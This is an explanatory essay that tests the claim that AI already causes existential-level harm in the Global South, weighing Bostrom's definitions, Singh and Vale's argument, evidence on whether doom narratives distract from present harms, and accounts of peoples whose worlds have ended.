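# Whether present-day AI harms to the Global South can count as existential-level risks

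## What do existential risk and the Global South mean?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), and it is now standard in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and engineered disease. The Global South is a political name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, where roughly five in six people live. In a 2021 essay, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale argued that AI already does people in the Global South harm as grave as the catastrophes that researchers fear from superintelligent machines. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about weapons, wages and water, and partly on what "existential" means.

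### Risk, and harm that has already happened

Bostrom uses three variables to describe how serious a risk is. Scope is the size of the population at risk. Severity (which he called "intensity" in 2002) is how badly the disaster would affect those people. Probability is how likely the disaster is, according to the most reasonable judgement of the current evidence.

Probability in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic detonation, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as the first human-made existential risk, because the decision-makers could not rule it out. He later gave the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether there is a hungry lion in it.

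A risk is something bad that may happen, whereas a present harm is already under way. If a drone strike killed a family last year, there is no probability left to estimate, but we still need to establish how many people died, how badly the survivors fared, and what caused it. The evidence for a present harm is usually much better than the evidence for a forecast, but the harm is only as large as the record shows, while a forecast can be about everyone.

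Harm and risk are not fully separate, because a harm in progress can carry risks of its own. If a mine poisons a river, the illness in the villages downstream is a harm, and the chance that the river never recovers, or that the villagers scatter and their language dies out, is a risk. Nobody can observe permanence, so anyone who calls a present harm existential in the standard sense, which implies permanence, is also making a forecast, however solid the evidence about what has happened so far.

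### Bostrom's two grids

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A global risk affects all of humankind and its successors. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal risk kills its targets, or damages them so badly and permanently that the kind of life they hoped for is largely out of reach. Examples include life in prison for one person and genocide for a people. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

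Bostrom warns against reading "endurable" as "tolerable". He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable only because humanity could eventually recover, and he calls both extremely horrible. He also says that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, since it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential. On this definition, a war could destroy several of the largest cities in South Asia and still not count as existential. Someone who lives in one of those cities might reasonably want a different vocabulary, and a good part of the dispute over the word "existential" comes from cases like this.

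Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides the grid more finely. Severity is now imperceptible, endurable or crushing. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, such as the loss of one hair. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life, and a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The paper also adds two levels of scope above "global". Trans-generational harms affect humanity for numerous generations, and pan-generational harms affect humanity over all, or almost all, future generations. The table gives Bostrom's own examples, without the imperceptible column.

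| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | A dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Destruction of cultural heritage | X: existential risk |

An existential risk is now one with at least crushing severity and at least pan-generational scope. ("At least", because Bostrom lets the axes run on, in brackets, to "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity.)

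The main change is which axis covers time. In 2002, irreversibility was part of intensity, and a terminal risk was one that its targets could not recover from. In 2013, the scope axis also measures how long the damage lasts, which makes it explicit that a disaster can devastate everyone alive without being existential. One example is a global tyranny that falls after thirty years, because later generations recover even though its victims do not.

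The new scope axis is a single scale from one person to all generations, and its top two levels both concern humanity as a whole. It has no obvious place for a harm that stays within one region but lasts ten generations, such as poisoned land or the permanent displacement of a people. Such a harm is no wider than "local" in space, but it lasts much longer than "local" suggests.

### Four ways to lose the future

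Extinction is only one of the four classes of existential risk that Bostrom distinguishes. He defines these classes using his own term, "technological maturity", which he defines as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and nobody manages to rebuild it.
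- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin those prospects for good.

(These replaced a more colourful set from 2002, "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", with somewhat different boundaries. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into something other than *Homo sapiens*.)

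In the definition of flawed realisation, "irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw afterwards, and "dismally" means that the outcome contains only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realised. Bostrom's clearest example is a small population that ekes out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem, leaving great technological powers unused. He thinks almost everyone would agree that this counts, but other cases are harder. He accepts that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on value judgements in a way that extinction and stagnation do not, so the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative.

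This matters for arguments about present harm because people with different moral outlooks can disagree about whether a future is dismally flawed, though not about whether humanity has gone extinct. A rich, technically mature world in which most people stay poor and powerless for good is at least a candidate for such a future. It would still have to meet both of Bostrom's conditions by being dismally and irremediably flawed, and the second condition is very demanding.

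### Ord's definition, and global catastrophic risk

Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave a shorter definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and of an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord adds that he does not mean to exclude the value of the environment, other animals or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

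Ord's wording usefully separates an event from the chance that it occurs. Strictly, a harm that is already happening cannot be a risk, but it could be the early part of an existential catastrophe or make a later one more likely. The phrase "present-day existential risk" does not distinguish between these two very different claims.

A global catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of very serious harm on a global scale from which humanity could still recover, which is a lower bar than existential risk. The term has no sharp definition. Some writers use it to include existential risks as the extreme end, but the narrower use, which excludes them, is more helpful when the question is what counts short of extinction. Some authors set a threshold, such as the billion deaths in Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification, which Goff (2025) describes. *Weltbevölkerungstag* (Rhein-Zeitung, July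 2026) reports a United Nations estimate that about 8.3 billion people are alive, so a billion deaths would mean about one person in eight. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed perhaps 3 to 6% of humanity, would not have met this threshold.

An existential catastrophe differs from a global one in that humanity can never recover from it, however many or few people die. A plague could kill half of humanity without being an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A regime that killed comparatively few people could be one if it took over the world and nobody could ever remove it. As Goff notes, a global catastrophe can still set off other events that end in an existential one, so even someone who cares only about existential catastrophes has reason to care about global ones.

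### The Global South

The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase "global south" in 1969, in an essay about the Vietnam War and the dominance of northern countries. Over the following decades, writers and officials adopted it as a less hierarchical replacement for "Third World". The term does not strictly follow geography. India is part of the South although it lies wholly north of the equator, and Australia and New Zealand usually count as North.

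Most statistics on the South cover "developing economies". UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which compiles many of them, uses the two terms for the same group in its trade figures. According to UNCTAD's *Classifications*, the group includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and all of Asia and Oceania except Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, which count as developed. Each state formally decides for itself whether it belongs, which is one reason the group's boundaries are open to dispute.

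Five in six people lived in a developing economy in 2023, according to UNCTAD's *Handbook of Statistics 2025* (2025). Of these, 68% lived in Asia and Oceania, 22% in Africa and 10% in the Americas. At that share, about 6.9 billion of today's 8.3 billion people live in developing economies. UNCTAD expects the share to reach six in seven by 2050, with Africa gaining most.

Other figures differ slightly because they are based on different groupings of countries. Carlos Correa (2025), speaking for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, gave 85%. UNCTAD's secretary-general, Rebeca Grynspan, gave 86% in an address to the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. The gap between 83% and 86% is about a quarter of a billion people.

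A more serious objection is that the category groups together countries with very little in common. The United Nations report *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) lists China and Singapore as developing economies in the same table as Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By UNCTAD's figures, output per head in 2023 was below $1,000 in many African economies and above $3,000 in most economies of developing Asia and the Americas. China is also one of the main producers of AI. Correa, who counts it within the South, cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranking that puts China ahead of the United States in 37 of 44 areas of technology. It is therefore wrong to assume that the North builds AI and the South suffers from it, since a company or government in the South can also build a harmful system and use it on people there.

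Despite this objection, the term is a reasonable first approximation for discussing who has a say over technology. Developing countries have 83% of the world's people and 39% of its output, according to a 2025 report summarised by Third World Network, a research and advocacy group. Many of them bargain as a bloc because they see their situation as shared. But the category is a poor unit for measuring harm. Evidence of damage from a mine in one district, or from a war in one country, does not establish harm to all of the Global South's 6.9 billion people, though the name makes that mistake easy.

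### How AI reaches people there

AI affects people in these countries through weapons, work, and the mines, data centres and waste that computing depends on. Armies can use it to guide drones, sort surveillance data and pick out targets. Companies pay people in poorer countries to label the data that AI systems learn from and to screen violent or abusive material, and the same systems may later replace other workers there. AI could also raise productivity, but the gains may be uneven and deepen existing inequalities, according to an economic outlook for 2026 that Third World Network summarised. The hardware requires mined metals, data centres need electricity and often water, and worn-out equipment becomes waste. Major economies and firms dominate AI development, as UNCTAD (2025) observed, so most of the decisions behind these effects are made elsewhere. The exceptions Correa mentions are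 Nigerian engineers who build drones to help farmers monitor crops, and drone industries for surveillance and mapping in Ethiopia and South Africa. Wars, badly paid piecework and polluting mines all existed long before AI, so assessing its harms means working out how much it has added in each case.

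## What is the argument that AI already poses existential-level harm to the Global South?

Singh and Vale make this argument in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a short guest post for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The post was part of the institute's "AI Lexicon", a series that invited alternatives to the usual ways of talking about AI. Singh and Vale object that researchers in the North have mostly decided what counts as an existential risk from AI, and have settled on superintelligent machines that turn against humanity. They claim that people in the South already face military, economic and environmental risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance".

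### The argument in steps

The essay is continuous prose, so any numbered version involves some interpretation. This one stays close to the text:

1. Whether a threat is existential depends on how vulnerable and how exposed people are, and not only on the threat itself.
2. Populations in the Global South are more vulnerable and more exposed than populations in the North, partly because of their colonial history.
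3. AI, which the North mostly develops, already brings military, economic and environmental hazards to those populations, and the extraction that supports it makes them more vulnerable still.
4. These hazards equal, in magnitude and moral significance, the ones that writers on AI existential risk predict.
5. So AI already poses existential-level harm to the Global South.
6. Research money and attention are limited, and talk of superintelligence draws them away from this harm.
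7. So the present and near-future harm deserves greater concern than the far-off catastrophes do.

The argument depends most on premise 4, the claim of equal magnitude, which has the least support. Singh and Vale cite work on drone casualties, chatbots in Philippine call centres and electronic waste, but they do not add up the harm or estimate the risk from superintelligence that they compare it with. They also say that Northern extraction "may already" be bringing about existential-level hazards, then state the equivalence without the "may".

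Behind the numbered argument is a political one. Singh and Vale think that the pursuit of capital already does to the South what people fear a superintelligence would do. They read Bostrom's "technological maturity" as the ability to colonise other planets, and conclude that the loss he worries about is only a lost chance to keep accumulating capital. That reading is uncharitable, since someone with no interest in growth or space travel can still think it would be terrible if everyone died. They are more convincing when they complain that writers describe AI as advancing beyond human control, which hides the role of the companies and governments that choose to build it.

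### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The first premise has its roots in disaster research, where an earthquake only counts as a risk if people have built something in the earthquake zone that it can knock down. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, apply this to existential risk by splitting it into three parts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

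The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society that makes it more likely to succumb, such as poor housing or an absent government. Exposure is how much of the society the hazard can reach, such as the number of people who live on a fault line. Liu and colleagues use the formula to sort causes, without putting numbers into it.

Suppose that two coastal societies have a million people each, and that the same storm has a 10% chance of striking both in any given year. In society A, 200,000 people live on the flood plain, and good shelters mean that a storm would kill 0.1% of them. In society B, 600,000 people live on the flood plain, and a storm would kill 2% of them. The expected deaths per year are:

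- Society A: 0.1 × 200,000 × 0.001 = 20
- Society B: 0.1 × 600,000 × 0.02 = 1,200

B's risk is sixty times A's because B has three times the exposure and twenty times the vulnerability. The storm itself explains none of the difference. Singh and Vale get this part of the argument right, and it applies well beyond storms. A shock that a rich country absorbs with unemployment insurance and working hospitals can ruin a poor one.

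But if the storm strikes, it kills 12,000 people in B, which is 1.2% of B's population and about one in 700,000 of the people alive today. Even if everyone in B lived on the flood plain and everyone there died, more than 99.9% of humanity would still be alive. The formula gives the size of a risk, but Singh and Vale also need a rule about whose survival has to be at stake before the risk is existential, and the formula doesn't contain one.

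Singh and Vale cannot get one from the paper either. Liu and colleagues broadly accept Bostrom's definition of the bad outcome, but object to the narrow range of paths towards it that researchers have studied. They think researchers focus too much on single catastrophes such as a nuclear war, and too little on "boring apocalypses", in which slow, interconnected failures weaken civilisation until a minor shock destroys it. The vulnerabilities they list are those of humanity as a whole: it has no asteroid defence, relies on a few staple crops, and keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false. At this step of the argument, Singh and Vale cite a later paper by the same three researchers, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020). *Apocalypse Now?*, a study of the Covid-19 pandemic, also describes existential risks as threats to "the entire future of humanity".

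Singh and Vale ask how fragile a particular society is, while the 2018 paper is about how fragile humanity as a whole is. There may be good reasons for this change, but it needs its own argument, and the fact that societies differ in vulnerability does not justify it.

The paper does support the idea that regional harm could contribute to a wider disaster. Liu and colleagues mention unemployment from automation, geopolitical disruption and computer-generated propaganda as effects of AI that are not catastrophic in themselves. They suggest that if these effects damage international cooperation badly enough, humanity could lose its ability to deal with engineered diseases, climate change or AI itself. They also say that local ecosystem collapse and growing global inequality increase exposure. The United Nations disaster-risk office took a similar approach in a 2023 report. According to *What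 could go wrong?*, a newsletter post on lists of possible crises, the office looked for hazards that could combine with vulnerabilities and exposures to set off a cascade towards global or existential catastrophe. On this approach, a regional harm matters because of what it might lead to, which is separate from how bad it is for the people it affects.

Unequal vulnerability hardly matters for hazards that no society could shelter from, however rich. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes the Earth's surroundings unfit for life. A superintelligence that set out to kill everyone and could do it would be another example. The differences between North and South matter most for hazards that some people can survive, which are the hazards Singh and Vale have in mind.

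### Sexy and unsexy risks

To explain why researchers on existential risk would have overlooked such large harms, Singh and Vale cite Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. As they summarise it, a sexy risk is easy to picture, fits within one academic field (asteroids belong to astronomy), arrives suddenly, and involves technology, which flatters human ingenuity even when the technology gets out of control. In a recorded talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann (2019) says that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect unsexy ones, play them down or relabel them as something else. She says this happens because unsexy risks are complex and develop slowly, which plays on our biases, and she thinks they may be far more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones.

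This plausibly explains why unsexy risks are neglected, but it doesn't show how large they are, since minor problems can also be gradual and dull. Showing that an unsexy risk is as large as a sexy one still requires measuring both.

The distinction also fits the three kinds of harm unevenly. Electronic waste and the slow loss of outsourced jobs are unsexy by any standard. A drone that picks its own target is sudden, technological and very easy to picture, and it already has an international campaign against it, as Singh and Vale themselves point out. (Her own leading example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation, which is an awkward companion for an essay that blames Northern extraction.)

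### Four claims in one essay

"AI poses existential-level harm to the Global South" can mean at least four things, and the essay contains support for each.

| Claim | What the essay contains | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Species-level | Even a good outcome with superintelligence, if it came with ecological collapse and widespread misery, should probably count as a flawed realisation | The damage ruins the future of humanity as a whole, and nobody can ever put it right |
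| Group-level | AI creates existential hazards for Southern populations and threatens people's survival | The survival or way of life of a particular people is at stake, and AI accounts for a real share of the threat |
| Contributory | Indirect social and cultural factors might cumulatively pose an existential risk | A causal path leads from the harm to a catastrophe for all of humanity, and the harm makes that catastrophe noticeably more likely |
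| Equivalence | Present risks match the predicted ones in magnitude and moral significance | The harm and the risk fit on a common scale, and come out roughly level |

These claims can be true or false independently, so evidence for one is not enough to establish another. If an army used AI to help wipe out a small people, that would be existential for them, but the chance of human extinction might not change. A faulty AI system for detecting missile launches could raise the chance of a catastrophe for everyone before it had hurt anyone. And if AI cut the incomes of a billion poor people for a generation, the total suffering might rival that of a great disaster, even if no people died out and every economy later recovered.

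Anyone making the group-level claim has to name a particular people, say what threatens its existence, and show what AI has added to that threat. "Southern populations" is too broad, because it covers about 6.9 billion people and nothing in the essay suggests that they are all at risk of destruction together.

The equivalence claim covers both magnitude and moral significance, which Singh and Vale do not separate. Magnitude depends on scope and severity, while moral significance could also depend on other things, such as whether the victims had any say or whether somebody else profited. On some moral views, a smaller harm could matter as much as a larger one because people inflicted it unjustly. Pointing out that humanity will survive does not refute the equivalence claim, since saying that a harm is *as bad as* an existential risk already allows that it may not be one.

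Singh and Vale might reply that this sorting begs the question, because it treats Bostrom's definition as the standard and everything else as a departure from it, when they aimed to challenge who gets to write the definitions. That is a fair objection about the word "existential", since no one has the sole right to define it. But anyone who used a new definition would still have to say who is in danger, of what, and for how long.

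The essay is most convincing when read as combining the group-level and equivalence claims. The phrase "existential-level" suggests a comparison, and the examples all concern what happens to people in the South, not what happens to humanity afterwards. The species-level claim rests on a brief appeal to flawed realisation, and the contributory claim appears mainly where the essay draws on Liu and his co-authors.

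### Does talk of AI apocalypse distract from present harm?

Singh and Vale end by complaining that far-off AI apocalypses distract from the hazards people in the Global South face now. Ignoring a harm does not make it bigger, so this complaint bears on what researchers and governments should do next, not on how large the hazards are.

This argument is common. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, uses that editorial as its main example of the view. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from today's pressing issues. One remarked that such stories are easy to tell, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

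Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the complaint as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their legislation at possible future systems.
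2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is the cause, and whether it would distract anybody. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have attracted the money first and caused the worry afterwards. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were powerful before it began, and industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their risks. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies are steering discussion towards the future. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline,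 and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators.

Swoboda and colleagues' main legislative example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to reduce existential risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention is not a fixed quantity and worry about one danger can increase worry about others.

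This is a good reply to the argument as they state it. (Co-author Risto Uuk lists an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, so he is hardly neutral.) But Singh and Vale describe a different mechanism, in which a research agenda set mostly in the North determines which problems people study with limited funds. None of the four effects is about research funding, and the examples come mainly from American politics and companies.

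#### Three survey experiments

The best direct test of distraction is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. About 86% of the sample was American, the rest was British, and nobody was recruited in the Global South.

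Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about existential risks should rate immediate harms lower than people who have read nothing.

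Headlines about existential risk from AI mostly did not distract people from its immediate harms. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

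In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and found no such effect (the estimate was 0.11 points *higher*), so the drop may well have been chance. Still, Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than their results, which they describe in the text as mixed. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

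The study did not test whether years of news coverage could gradually distract people, because respondents saw only five headlines on one afternoon. The immediate harms that worried them most, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, are also ones an American reader can easily imagine at home. Someone could be very worried about deepfakes in a US election without thinking about a drone strike in Libya.

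Apocalyptic messages may influence the public less than their critics fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to get people to act on AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

#### What the news covers

Surveys measure what people think after reading the news. To find out what was in it, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the negative effects that each article reported and sort them into categories. That left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. An article could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

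| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (includes economic and political) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in only 7% of articles, and African outlets gave it the lowest share of any region. Economic risks alone appeared in about a quarter of all articles, so it is hard to see how existential risk could have crowded out everything else.

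The figure for the environment supports Singh and Vale's argument better. The environment is one of their three kinds of harm, and it barely featured, while existential risk got almost four times as much coverage. Right-leaning outlets also gave existential risk the most space (9.1% of articles, against 6.8% in left-leaning ones) and the environment the least (0.7% against 2.4%). It seems more likely that right-leaning editors were less interested in the environment, though the pattern would also fit existential risk displacing it.

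The sample has serious gaps for a question about the Global South. It contains no articles from Latin America and only English-language articles from elsewhere, so it covers only part of the press in much of Africa and Asia. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. When they checked the model's sorting against 1,060 effects they had labelled by hand, about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong. They kept only the six categories in which the model did reasonably well, none of which covers military harm.

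#### Money and policy

The complaint about research funding remains largely untested. Survey ratings of people's worries and counts of newspaper articles don't show how foundations divide their grants. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and support for AI policies, but their published article concentrates on the three ratings. Even a full set of those answers would describe the opinions of American and British adults, not how funders allocate research budgets.

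The funding question is also hard to answer because it depends on what funders would otherwise have done. Much of the money for existential-risk research has come from a few technology billionaires. Without an interest in superintelligence, they might have funded studies of electronic waste in Ghana, but they might equally have funded a university hospital. A proper test would follow funders over time to see whether those that took up existential risk then cut their spending on present harms by more than similar funders that did not.

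The evidence from California and Washington shows that lawmakers can work on present harms while others talk about extinction, but it doesn't show that they work on present harms in the South. A law against deepfakes does nothing for a family that lives beside a polluted mine in another country. If Northern governments neglect that family, the reason may just be that they put their own voters' present-day problems first, and concern about superintelligence may have little to do with it.

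## Can a harm be existential if it threatens one people and not all of humanity?

A harm that threatens only one people is not existential in the standard sense unless it leads to something much larger. But in his 2002 paper, Bostrom calls the destruction of a single people a "local terminal" risk. His examples are permanent enslavement and a genocide that annihilates a people, which he says happened to several Native American nations. A ten-year Nazi-style Reich, which he thinks humanity could eventually recover from, could still be a local terminal risk for the ethnic groups it persecuted.

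Bostrom describes the end of a people in much the same way as the end of humanity's prospects. In both cases, the victims either die out or have their potential permanently and drastically curtailed. The main difference is who the victims are. If Singh and Vale gave up the word "existential", they could therefore say that AI threatens the survival of particular peoples without changing Bostrom's definitions.

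Bostrom's critics object most to the next passage, where he lists disasters people have lived through, including Bhopal, smallpox, AIDS and both world wars. He accepts that these were tragic for those immediately affected, but says that for humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He argues that they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decide the long-term fate of our species.

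### The case for lowering the threshold

In "Endgame Philosophy", the first chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods call Bostrom's threshold callous and too high to be useful. They point out that no event in recorded history meets it, and claim that nobody would be left to verify one that did. Their argument confuses an event with the risk of it. We can study the risk of a nuclear war that hasn't happened, and if civilisation collapsed for good, survivors would know about it.

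Their best argument is about what the perpetrators of genocide are trying to do:

1. People who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth and install a new one under their own rules.
2. They want this change to be permanent.
3. A permanent constraint on humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.
4. So genocide threatens the whole species, and not only its immediate victims.

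Schuster and Woods support this with a passage from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for testing changes in human nature.

One problem is that Bostrom requires the loss of potential to be drastic as well as permanent. If a government destroys one people and then falls, the loss of that people is permanent, but most of humanity's potential remains. Another is that the argument concerns what perpetrators want, and they often fail. The argument does work for a genocidal regime that conquers the world and can never be removed, but Bostrom's definition already covers that case. Schuster and Woods are more convincing when they say that nothing in the human condition stops people from committing genocide again. That is a reason to worry about the future, but it supports only the weaker claim that genocide could contribute to an existential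 catastrophe.

Schuster and Woods also complain that researchers on existential risk ignore the large literature on genocide. Bostrom had observed that a database of academic papers listed about 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020, they found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. Existential-risk researchers thus had plenty to read on genocide, but the results also support Bostrom's complaint that human extinction is understudied, since it had about one paper for every seventy on genocide.

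In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods say they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. In the philosophy of Søren Kierkegaard, Simone de Beauvoir and others, the word concerns what it is like to live a precarious, mortal life. Schuster and Woods conclude that reducing existential risk only makes sense in concrete situations of suffering, such as colonialism and racism. Their meaning is older than Bostrom's, but everybody's life is precarious and mortal, so we would still need another way to identify the peoples who are in danger of disappearing.

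### Peoples whose world has already ended

Schuster and Woods rely partly on Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar who writes about climate change. Whyte (2018) argues in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* that Indigenous peoples have already endured the hardships that many other people dread most about the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crash, drastic relocation and cultural disintegration.

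Whyte's examples include the nineteenth-century relocation of Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma. The move took them to a different climate, and they lost many of their relationships with the plants and animals of their homeland. Whyte and Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, suggest that when a people loses access to a culturally or economically important species, the loss is comparable to that species going extinct. A count of extinct species would not include this loss, because the species survives elsewhere.

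Whyte says that his ancestors, the Anishinaabe (a group of related peoples that includes the Potawatomi), would have seen the present as a dystopia in which their societies have "dramatically curtailed collective agency". This closely resembles Bostrom's phrase about drastically curtailing potential, but applies to a people instead of a species. *Climate Change: An Unprecedentedly Old Catastrophe* (2019) also describes permanent harm, in which Indigenous peoples have suffered the "irreversible collapse of their ecosystems" and lost relationships with hundreds of species.

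The history Whyte describes also counts against the "ripples" passage. He quotes Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, who put the loss of Indigenous people in the Americas at 50 million. Around half a billion people were alive in 1500, so this would be about a tenth of humanity, though the deaths occurred over many decades. It is hard to believe that this made no significant difference to total human suffering. Bostrom's claim about the long-term fate of the species is more plausible, since the world's population recovered and kept growing.

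However, Whyte's own examples show that a people can survive a catastrophe. The Potawatomi still exist, and Whyte writes as one of them. He quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who says that Native Americans saw the end of their worlds and also "survived the apocalypse". Calling a harm existential for a people could mean that it ends their way of life, that it might end the people themselves, or that it has already ended them. Whyte's main evidence is for the end of a way of life. His purpose also differs from Singh and Vale's, because he objects to stories in which today's world is stable and the disaster is still to come.

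### Whose potential counts?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the definition of existential risk for the values built into it. They think the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts:

- Transhumanism: there is value in humans becoming, or giving way to, technologically enhanced beings.
- Total utilitarianism: the best future is the one with the largest total of wellbeing.
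- Strong longtermism: in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run.

Cremer and Kemp say that few people hold this combination of views. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists of any kind, and total utilitarians are only a subset of those. They also point out the odd result that Bostrom's definition would count humanity living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years, but without major technological progress, as an existential catastrophe, just as it counts extinction.

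Judging a harm by its effect on humanity's potential requires someone to decide what a small people's way of life contributes to that potential. Cremer and Kemp ask why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should find a long future without industry abhorrent. If potential means progress towards technological maturity, the end of a people who live by hunting or herding might hardly count as a loss. If it includes the variety of ways people can live, the end of such a people is a permanent loss to everyone, though one such loss would probably not be drastic for humanity as a whole.

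But Cremer and Kemp's reform would narrow the central concept rather than extend it to threats to particular peoples. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are good. They think it is easier to agree on what could cause extinction than on what would ruin our potential. Singh and Vale can cite them to dispute that Bostrom's definition is neutral, but not to support calling harm to the Global South "existential-level".

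### What does it mean for a people to cease to exist?

A people can end without all its members being killed. In *Genocide and Social Death*, Card (2003) argues that social death is the distinctive evil of genocide. People have "social vitality" when relationships within and across generations give them an identity that makes their lives meaningful. They suffer social death when they lose those relationships. Any children then born to them without a connection to earlier generations are "natally alienated", a term Card takes from Orlando Patterson's work on slavery.

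On this account, the victims of genocide are individuals, but they suffer a harm they could only suffer as members of a group. Suppose a government takes all of a people's children and raises them in another language and religion. Nobody has died, and the children may grow up healthy. But the parents have nobody to pass their traditions on to, and within a few decades nobody may be living as a member of that people. The 1948 Genocide Convention lists forcible transfer of children as a genocidal act, alongside killing and measures to prevent births.

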